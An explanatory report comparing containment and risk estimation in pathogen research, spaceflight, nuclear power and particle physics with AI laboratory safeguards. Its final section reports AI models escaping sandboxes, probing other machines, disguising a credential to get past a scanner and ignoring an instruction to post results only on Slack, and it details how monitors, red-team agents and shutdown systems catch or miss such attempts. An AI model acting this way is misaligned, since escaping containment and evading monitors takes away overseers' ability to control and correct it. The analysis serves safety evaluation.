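The lack of data mattered most in a dispute over influenza. In 2011 two research groups, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that 39 influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, and that the pause lasted a year. The US government stopped new funding for this kind of work in October 2014.

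Two months later, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk of a pandemic:

1. US laboratories that handled select agents had reported four infections at BSL-3 in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year.
2. Simple models gave a chance of 5% to 60% that one infected worker would start a worldwide outbreak.
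3. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year of causing a pandemic.
4. A pandemic might infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

They put the possible toll at 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, although their inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. They multiplied the deaths by the probability to get an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work. They presented the calculation as an illustration and asked others to challenge it.

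Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that average BSL-3 laboratories were the wrong comparison, because his staff handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets, worked in pairs with animals, were vaccinated against the strain and would take an antiviral drug after any exposure. None of the reported infections had involved a virus, so he started from a rate below one in 70,000 per worker per year. He then reduced that rate for each precaution and concluded that, in his laboratory of ten workers, an infection that spread to someone else would occur far less than once in 33 billion years.

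If both sides use the same chance of spread from the original models, their results differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks down this difference.

| Step in the calculation | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory per year | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 7,000 | 14 times |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | No adjustment | Divides by 10 | 10 times |
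| Vaccine and antiviral drug prevent infection | No adjustment | Cuts the rate by 65%, then by 80% | 14 times |
| Treated workers give off less virus | No adjustment | Divides by 100 | 100 times |
| Quarantine of exposed workers | No adjustment | Divides by 100 | 100 times |
| Virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | No adjustment | Divides by 2 | 2 times |

Only the first row comes from a different reading of the accident record, and even that difference is doubtful. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015) that zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years do not show that the infection rate is below one in 2,044. By the rule of three, the rate for viruses could be as high as about one in 680 per laboratory per year, close to the one in 500 they had used for all microbes.

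Almost all of the gap therefore comes from Fouchier's reductions. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that his precautions justify some reduction, but they call the factor of ten arbitrary and think he counted the vaccine and drug twice, since many workers in the original record already had similar protection. They estimate from clinical data that treatment would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times. Quarantine helps only if someone notices the exposure first, and in several past infections no one did.

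Their best argument concerns accidents that Fouchier's calculation leaves out. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent out material that they believed was harmless but that contained, or may have contained, live anthrax, Ebola or H5N1. The sending laboratory's cabinets and vaccines can't protect workers at the receiving laboratory, who don't know what they have received. Staff in an AI laboratory could similarly send out code or results without knowing that a model had sabotaged them.

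Fouchier had some supporting evidence. He knew of no infections in a decade of similar transmission studies and no recorded release in a century of influenza research, although he accepted that nobody knows what caused a 1977 epidemic that some people blame on a laboratory. His laboratory was very probably safer than the average BSL-3 laboratory. But he admitted that nobody knew exactly how well each precaution worked, so his figure of 33 billion years is based mostly on numbers he chose.

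The formula by Ord and colleagues shows how little we can conclude from such a figure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's model is wrong and the true risk is one in 10,000 per year, the lowest estimate Lipsitch and Inglesby gave. The overall risk is then about one in a million per year, roughly 30,000 times his upper figure. That would still be a small risk in most fields, but a pandemic could kill many millions of people.

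The dispute also affected the case for doing the research at all. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would weaken the main reason for making it, which was to learn which natural strains might cause a human pandemic. Safety tests on a weakened AI model raise a similar question, because a model too weak to be dangerous may reveal little about a dangerous one.

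### The rule of one in 100 million

This field came closest to a quantified guarantee in the 1970s, when scientists first learned to move genes between species. Many worried that a gut bacterium with a dangerous new gene might escape and spread. The two responses were to disable the bacterium and to confine the work to special buildings. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes one such building, a containment facility that the European Molecular Biology Laboratory finished in Heidelberg in 1977, with 200 square metres of medium- and high-risk laboratories.

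For some experiments, the US National Institutes of Health required bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Its 1976 guidelines allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to preserve the new DNA in tests that simulated the natural environment, whether by surviving or by passing the DNA to a hardier bacterium. The best-known strain needed two substances that are scarce in nature, one to build its cell wall and the other to make its DNA.

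By the rule of three, testers need about 300 million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100 million. That many AI training runs would be infeasible, but a millilitre of dense culture contains about a billion bacteria. A technician could spread the bacteria on a plate without the two substances they need to grow, wait a day or two and count the colonies.

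Testing was possible for other reasons too. The cells were nearly identical, so a result for one batch applied to the next, and the technician could see every survivor. A bacterium could recover only through a chance mutation or by picking up DNA, and it could not recognise the test and wait for it to end. The rule also limited survival, which is much easier to measure than harm to people. It allowed some cells to survive, and at the permitted rate a litre of the same culture could still contain around 10,000 survivors.

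OpenAI's Control Room also makes a model depend on something the laboratory controls, but that dependence is in the software that runs the model. If someone copied the model onto other machines, it could run without Control Room, whereas the bacterium carried its weakness with it. A closer equivalent would be a model that cannot work at all without something only the laboratory can supply. Testers would still have to attack that mechanism deliberately instead of relying on random trials.

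### Review before the experiment

Another safeguard is to rule out some experiments beforehand. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) applies a principle from the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for medical research. Under this principle, scientists may put lives at risk only if the benefits are large enough and they can't obtain them more safely. A reviewer who follows it must ask what else the laboratory could do with the same money and time.

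The US health department ended its funding pause in December 2017 and set up a special review for enhanced pathogens. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that, to qualify, a pathogen had to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, be likely to cause serious illness or death, and result from work that increased one of these properties. Microbes found in nature did not count, however dangerous they were.

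In the first few years, only about three projects met this description and reached the department's reviewers. Such experiments may be rare, or the definition and the funding agencies' own screening may have kept others out. Three decisions are too few to show how often the reviewers would miss a dangerous experiment.

In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) mainly criticised the secrecy of the process. They wanted the government to publish each review before the work began and a senior official to sign every approval. They also called for a common international approach, because a project that one country refuses could otherwise move to another.

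The government widened its rules in 2024, but in May 2025, the day before the new policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. He also told them to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (work that makes a pathogen more harmful in certain ways) until a new policy was ready. By the time of the order, scientists had been arguing about review rules for more than 13 years.

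OpenAI's review of training runs will probably cover more of the risky work than a review that relies on a funder to pick out the dangerous projects, because OpenAI's guidelines require a documented case for every frontier run. But it has the same problem with secrecy that Inglesby and Lipsitch criticised, since people outside the company who might suffer from a bad decision usually can't read the case beforehand.

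### How well the analogy holds

Biologists usually know roughly what they are working with before they start. The US guidelines include *Agent Summary Statements*, which describe known microbes and recommend containment for particular kinds of work, as a starting point for the laboratory's own assessment. An AI company has no such reference for a model it hasn't trained yet. It has to infer the model's abilities from earlier models and then test it, and training may give the model a dangerous ability after staff have chosen the safeguards.

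Work on enhanced pathogens is closer to advanced AI research. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that until someone has made an altered virus, nobody can know whether it will be less deadly or whether existing vaccines will work against it. Biologists' estimates of the risk of these experiments differed by a factor of millions, although they had much more experience with influenza than anyone has with frontier AI models.

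A pathogen also doesn't plan. It may evolve resistance to a drug, but it doesn't look for a faulty drain or behave well during an inspection. A capable model might look for flaws in its containment and behave well while being tested, as the escapes from AI test environments suggest. Most biosafety measures guard against spills, leaks and human mistakes, so their record is weak evidence of how well such measures would contain a system that searches for a way out. Pathogens and models can both multiply after an escape, but a copied model would need suitable computers, while a virus needs only people to infect. However, the copy might be able to start work within minutes, without causing any illness that would alert people to the escape.

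These differences mostly make AI containment harder, but there is still a good case for graded levels. They let a laboratory concentrate its resources on the work that could do the most harm, and require it to decide on precautions before it feels pressure to continue. Strict rules for the most dangerous microbes may be one reason those microbes cause so few laboratory infections. The total number of laboratory infections also seems to have fallen since the middle of the 20th century. A survey published in 1951 found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths in the United States alone.

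Blacksell and colleagues, who report these trends, interpret them cautiously. Fewer people work with the most dangerous microbes, which would lower the number of infections even if the rules had no effect, and gaps in reporting could explain part of the fall over time. Also, 12 of the 16 escapes involved microbes from the second-highest risk group. The record is consistent with graded containment reducing risk substantially, but it doesn't show by how much.

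AI laboratories could keep better records than biologists have. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central register of incidents and near misses where AI is used in biology. A similar register for training runs could include the total number of runs, a denominator that biology lacks, because systems such as Control Room already give every research job an identifier. If companies published this total along with every escape and blocked attempt, outsiders could calculate an escape rate for past models, though the next model might still behave differently.

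## Predicted and actual failure in spaceflight, nuclear power and physics

Biologists seldom had a predicted accident rate to compare with the actual one. Engineers in spaceflight and nuclear power published such predictions, and anyone can check them by counting the accidents, the flights and the years of reactor operation.

### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and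 management gave the very low ones. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about one in every 68 flights. If management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%.

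The engineers disagreed, however, about the failure rate of the main engines. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. The better estimates came from people who counted past failures. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights failed, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that special care might bring this slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials rejected the comparison, arguing that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. By the rule of three, the 24 successful Shuttle flights before *Challenger* could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 8.

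NASA also reinterpreted warnings. The O-rings were not designed to erode at all, but on an earlier flight hot gas had eroded one to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of its full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three", even though nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

The rule for turbine blades changed in a similar way. NASA had originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. After cracks appeared, it certified blades for 1,375 seconds, the running time at which it had found the earliest cracks, and then stopped counting a crack as a failure unless the blade broke. Feynman thought NASA had relaxed the criteria because engineers could not meet the original ones fast enough to keep to the launch schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later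 called this process the normalisation of deviance. It happened again before the loss of *Columbia*, when managers came to treat pieces of foam hitting the Shuttle as a maintenance problem.

An AI laboratory could make the same mistake if its staff treated a series of blocked escape attempts only as evidence that the barrier is strong.

Feynman found that one part of the Shuttle programme had kept its standards. A separate group tested the flight software, acting as a hostile customer, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. It had found only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because the record was so good, and Feynman urged NASA to refuse. The software teams worked to the same launch schedule as everyone else, so time pressure did not make lower standards inevitable.

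### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers calculate the risk of an accident by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which has four steps:

1. List the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside electricity, and estimate how often each happens.
2. Draw an event tree for each one. The tree branches at every safety system that should respond, depending on whether it works, and some of the branches end in damage to the reactor core.
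3. Draw a fault tree for each safety system. This works backwards from the system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.
4. Multiply the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along each path to core damage, and add up the paths.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once every 20 years, all its backup generators fail in one of every 1,000 such outages, and staff fail to restore power in time in one of every ten of those cases. This sequence of failures would damage the core once every 200,000 years.

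The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, was the first full assessment of the risk of reactor accidents. It studied two American plants and estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Three major accidents have since melted the cores of power reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted. By 2011 the world had about 14,500 reactor-years of experience, which works out to one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, about four times the predicted rate.

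The strength of this evidence against the prediction depends on what one counts. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least as many accidents if the true rate were one in 20,000.

| What one counts | Accidents | Expected number | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, up to Fukushima | 3 | 0.7 | 4% |
| The same, with each Fukushima reactor separate | 5 | 0.7 | 0.1% |
| The same as the first row, without Chernobyl | 2 | 0.7 | 16% |
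| World, up to 2026 (about 21,000 reactor-years) | 3 | 1.0 | 9% |
| United States only (about 4,500 reactor-years) | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |

The 0.1% is misleading because it treats the failures of three reactors hit by the same tsunami as independent. The other rows suggest the prediction was too low, but the evidence is far weaker than the evidence against the estimate by NASA's management.

Estimates of the risk of nuclear accidents differ depending on which events are counted and how much weight recent years are given. In 2012 Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted Chernobyl and each of the three Fukushima reactors, and concluded that the world could expect a major accident every 10 to 20 years. In 2014 Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used a model that gives recent years more weight, and found that Fukushima had raised the estimated risk for the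 following year tenfold. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette later studied about 200 events, large and small. They found that the rate of costly events had fallen considerably, especially after Chernobyl, but the worst ones had become more extreme. They estimated an even chance of another accident on the scale of Fukushima within 60 to 150 years.

The industry replies that past reactors differ from present ones. Chernobyl's design was unstable at low power and lacked a full containment building, and American operators changed their training and control rooms after Three Mile Island. The falling rate of costly events supports this. But if these changes are a reason to exclude old accidents, they are also a reason to exclude many of the old years without accidents. Designers of some new reactors calculate less than one core-damage accident in a million reactor-years. At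 one per million, a world fleet of 440 such reactors would run for about 2,300 years, on average, before an accident, so experience cannot confirm the figure.

The multiplication also covers only events that somebody has listed. At Fukushima, the tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's design allowed for, and it disabled 12 of the 13 emergency generators. TEPCO, the owner, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of that size was possible but had not yet acted on the result.

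Probabilistic risk assessment is still useful for finding weak points. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave more weight to small leaks and operator error than regulators did, and four years later a stuck valve and confused operators caused the accident at Three Mile Island. An AI laboratory could draw an event tree for an AI system's escape and learn which barrier most needs work, even if it had little confidence in the estimated total probability.

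### Apollo's quarantine

NASA's quarantine for the first Moon landings covered a whole facility, its staff and everything that entered it, much as a laboratory-wide protocol does. In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that astronauts would bring back organisms that could destroy life on Earth, as Carter recounts in *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001). NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston to prevent this. The plan was:

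1. The capsule would stay sealed from its entry into the atmosphere until a crane lifted it onto an aircraft carrier.
2. The astronauts would walk through a sealed tunnel into a converted trailer, which would take them to Houston.
3. They would remain in quarantine until three weeks after the landing on the Moon, while technicians exposed more than 100 species of plants and animals to Moon dust behind biological barriers.
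4. Anyone who touched lunar material would join them.

An interagency committee oversaw the quarantine plan, but NASA held nine of its 17 seats. With months to go, NASA decided that a sealed capsule might suffocate the crew, so the capsule would let out air on its way down. The astronauts would then climb out at sea in isolation suits. The plan also allowed staff to break quarantine in a medical emergency, so an astronaut who became seriously ill from a lunar microbe would have gone to hospital.

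The building was not ready either. In December 1968 inspectors listed 140 deficiencies, and in a rehearsal the following March every laboratory in the facility lost containment. The head of the inspection team suggested testing the finished building with the hardy and very infectious bacterium that causes Q fever. NASA's managers objected and the oversight committee advised against it, because a leak might make thousands of people ill. Their caution was reasonable, since Q fever was certain to be harmful and lunar microbes probably did not exist, but it means that they did not trust the building to contain a known pathogen.

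After Apollo 11 returned in July 1969, the astronauts found seawater in their isolation suits, which suggested that the suits leaked. A technician got Moon dust on his hand from a film magazine. Gloves on the sealed cabinets tore, and a steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. By then 19 people were in quarantine, and NASA concealed most of them from the public.

In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?*, Degroot (2023) contrasts this record with NASA's assurances that its safeguards were impermeable. IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined* quotes his verdict that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". He may be a little hard on the laboratory, whose staff noticed several of the breaches and quarantined the exposed people as planned. The capsule had no such second barrier, because nobody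 could have recovered a microbe that escaped into the Pacific. An AI laboratory with ineffective barriers would have a similarly clean record if its models never tried to escape.

### The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also had to consider a danger that nobody had observed. Their Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons at very high energy. Critics feared that it might create microscopic black holes that would grow inside the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

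In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) argued mainly from collisions that had already happened. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times at energies at least as high as the LHC's. The LHC would produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over its planned life. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the much larger Sun has survived about a billion.

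LHC collisions differ importantly from cosmic-ray collisions because the LHC's beams meet head-on, so a new particle might move slowly enough to stay in the Earth. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates flies onwards at high speed and might pass straight through the planet. Electrically charged black holes from cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth anyway, but neutral ones might not.

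White dwarfs and neutron stars resolve this because they are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. Giddings and Mangano worked through the details in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). If black holes could consume the Earth in less than its natural lifetime, those created by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs in far less time, yet astronomers observe white dwarfs that are billions of years old. Neutron stars provide a second check, which fails only if both the highest-energy cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei and the expected neutrinos are either missing or interact with matter in an unusual way.

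Ord and colleagues think this argument is well built because each part applies if the previous one fails. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge and stop inside the Earth, which has survived them. If that is also wrong, the survival of dense stars limits how dangerous black holes could be.

An earlier safety argument, for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York, was more fragile. One analysis needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk from strangelets was below two in a billion per year. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case had overlooked a selection effect. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. They corrected for this and got an even lower risk, below one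 in a trillion per year, but nobody knew that when the machine started.

Mangano, who co-wrote both LHC papers, once spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of a flawed assessment, perhaps one in 10 or one in 100, matters far more than such a figure. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They did not think anyone had justified so low a number. Serious physicists do make such errors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium.

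The independence of the 2008 review is also open to question, because CERN's management commissioned it and four of its five authors worked at CERN. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes five cases of this kind and raises the question of who should decide whether such a project goes ahead. Still, outsiders could check every step of the LHC argument against published observations, which they cannot do with most AI safety cases.

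### Does AI research have a natural experiment?

To make an argument equivalent to the cosmic-ray argument for the LHC, an AI laboratory would need many past cases of systems at least as capable as its next model, with at least as much freedom to act, and some way of knowing that no disaster followed. Its own record does not qualify because earlier AI models are usually weaker than the next one, whereas cosmic rays go well beyond the LHC's energy. Even in physics, the argument does not automatically extend to a more powerful machine. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to redo the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

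The closest comparison for advanced AI is probably human attackers. Skilled people have tried to break into computers for decades, and the internet still works. This gives some reassurance about a model that is no better than they are, but little about one that finds flaws they missed or runs as thousands of copies at once. Attackers have also done serious damage without bringing down the internet. Unlike models, people need sleep, fear prison and mostly want the internet to keep working.

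Without a natural experiment, developers can only calculate the risk. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Tegmark and three of his students have proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly below one in three million. Compton could base his calculation on known nuclear physics, but no comparable theory relates a model's training to its behaviour, so the AI figure would depend mostly on judgement.

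### Are serious accidents inevitable?

Sociologists have disagreed since the 1980s about whether good organisation can prevent accidents in systems like these. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that it cannot if a system is both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to the next, with no time to stop and think. In such a system, several small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident that operators do not understand until it is over. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one adds connections that can also go wrong.

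Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to do better than Perrow's theory suggests, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" put safety ahead of output, had people check each other's work, trained constantly and rewarded staff who reported mistakes. In busy periods, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. On one carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The officers diverted aircraft already in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool, and they commended the sailor at a formal ceremony the next day.

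The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls, some caused partly by safeguards, in a record that had looked like a good case for the Berkeley group because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder on a fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin caused the alarm there to order nuclear-armed fighters to take off. In 1968 a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near a radar station in Greenland. The bomber was there to confirm that the station had not been attacked, but a nuclear explosion from the crash would have looked exactly like an attack. Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow more strongly, and that secrecy and fear of blame had kept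 the military from learning as much as it could.

This does not settle the dispute. The military did avoid an accidental detonation, and Perrow gave no accident rate that a good record could refute. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so its work cannot show how often others with the same habits fail.

On Perrow's view, an AI laboratory rushing to release a model should simplify its systems and slow them down. The rush removes the slack that lets people understand a small fault before it spreads, and each new monitor or automatic response may interact with the others in ways that nobody tested. On the Berkeley view, the laboratory can stay safe if its leaders actually give up speed when safety requires it, and if engineers who stop an expensive run over a false alarm get thanks instead of a bad review. OpenAI's rule that on-call staff should pause a run when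 they cannot rule out a breach fits this view well. However, a frontier laboratory keeps changing the systems it has to control, unlike carrier crews, who practise the same operations for years on familiar aircraft.

Laboratory staff can pause a training run and lose little except time and money. The systems that worried Perrow most are harder to stop, because a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown and a crew cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air. A training run is therefore less tightly coupled than those systems, as long as the model has not copied itself to someone else's computers.

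## Tests of containment, monitoring and shutdown in AI laboratories

The option to pause a training run helps only if someone notices the problem and the run then stops. A laboratory can test both by staging a known problem, such as an attempt to leave a sandbox, and measuring how often a safeguard catches it or how long the response takes. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 staged attempts, its catch rate is about 95% for similar attempts by similar models on a similar network.

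Testers sometimes make a test harder than real use by giving the attacker inside information that a model would not normally have. They may also make it easier than real use by choosing an attack that the engineers already know about.

### Attacks on the sandbox

After the September escape, OpenAI used teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest hacking skills, to look for weaknesses in its research environments. The agents worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure and received its code and configuration details, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). Their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal security boundaries.

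The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape virtual machines, and hardware side channels that let agents exchange messages. One of these channels depended on timing, which the seL4 confidentiality proof does not cover. Business Standard reports that the agents also found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet.

OpenAI's main result, according to a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, was that the agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out escape by a difficult route or by one that sets off an alarm. If an alarm went off, the laboratory would depend on its staff to stop the run in time.

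Access to the code made this a harder test of the controls than a model in training usually poses. The isolated copies may have made it easier, because a copy may not contain every mistake in the live network. In August OpenAI said it had designed its network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service would not by itself give a model access to the internet. A month later, a DNS mistake let a model reach an outside chatbot.

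The number of flaws found also doesn't show how many remain. Engineers can estimate this by having two teams search separately and comparing what they find. If each team finds 20 flaws and 10 of them are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10, or 40. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 10 remain. But this assumes the searches are independent. Two teams of agents built on the same model would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so the estimate would be too low.

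OpenAI has since reserved computing power to continue these attacks so they can also cover later changes to the network. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

### Replays of known incidents

Business Today reported that when OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face, the new monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. A replay like this can make a monitor look better than it is, partly because the engineers already knew about the attack. The recorded agents also could not react to the monitor, whereas a model that knew about it might change its behaviour. And a laboratory can only replay incidents that somebody noticed, so the test leaves out the attacks that are hardest to detect.

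The replay was also a single trial. At 95% confidence, one success in one trial rules out only catch rates below 5%. The replay also did not measure false alarms. If one session in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff will get about 100 false alarms for each real case, even if the monitor catches every one. They may then start to dismiss alerts, and the monitor would do little good despite performing well in the replay. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's builders had never seen, mixed with a large amount of ordinary work.

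The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have detected the July activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a way to detect the attack but was not using it in that evaluation. A monitor's overall catch rate depends on how much of the work it covers. If a monitor covers 90% of the work and catches 99% of the serious misbehaviour there, it catches about 89% overall, assuming misbehaviour is equally common in the rest.

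OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though it says the figure varies a great deal between jobs. The company has extended its monitoring despite this added demand, and says that by November it covered all internal deployments that use tools.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and published the results on a public website, as the task's general instructions suggested. Earlier models had given up, so a half-hour test, or one with an older model, would have made the sandbox look secure.

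In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. OpenAI then reran the model in a small set of situations where the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged every case they missed to be of low severity.

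The model could act differently the second time, which made this test more realistic than a recording in one respect but also harder to interpret. OpenAI notes that the model would not necessarily attempt the same forbidden action again, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed situation was imperfect. If it doesn't, there may be no misbehaviour for the monitor to detect.

The low-severity label is also questionable. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that could have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The model did little damage in these cases partly because its actions failed. Grading the cases by what the model attempted would be more useful for a safety case, because the next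 attempt might succeed.

OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests, and found that improving a model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, compares repeatedly patching the latest problem to sitting on a time bomb. Both could be right, because the patches may work well against known failures while leaving the laboratory unprepared for a new kind. Once developers have trained a model to pass a test, passing it is also weaker evidence about the model's other behaviour.

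### From an alert to a stop

A measurement of monitoring delay depends on its starting point. OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed a session within 30 minutes of its completion, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. That is quick for a ten-minute session, but a long-running model may work for days before its session ends. The August target has a similar gap, because its 30 minutes begin when the monitoring system first flags a concern. The Hugging Face replay is more informative because it measured the delay from the moment the agents left the sandbox.

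Control Room deals with the last part of the delay, between an order to stop and the end of the model's output. A stop order applies to every model the job uses. It can take up to 35 seconds to work because engines, which receive too many requests to check each one with the central service, can briefly rely on a stored answer. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

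The rule that engines refuse all requests when Control Room fails also applies when an attacker interferes with it. The Insider reports that the rule already covered frontier research in November and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The rule prevents a broken stop service from leaving every model running. But it also allows one fault to halt all the company's research, which might tempt staff to run urgent work outside the system. OpenAI continuously searches for such work, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

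The 35-second maximum is OpenAI's own figure. CIOL notes that the company has not published independent results for different operating conditions, or said how often it has used Control Room to end a job. Even if the figure is exact, the total delay is

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop.

In September, a person was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. The run had been expected to stop automatically, and NDTV quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that its failure to do so led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

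OpenAI's August rule on pausing within 30 minutes presumably covered a model's contact with the live internet. If so, the response took about five times as long as it should have. If Control Room had existed and the monitor had sent it a stop order, the model's output would probably have ended within a minute. Even with Control Room, the run could have lasted just as long if nobody had sent the order.

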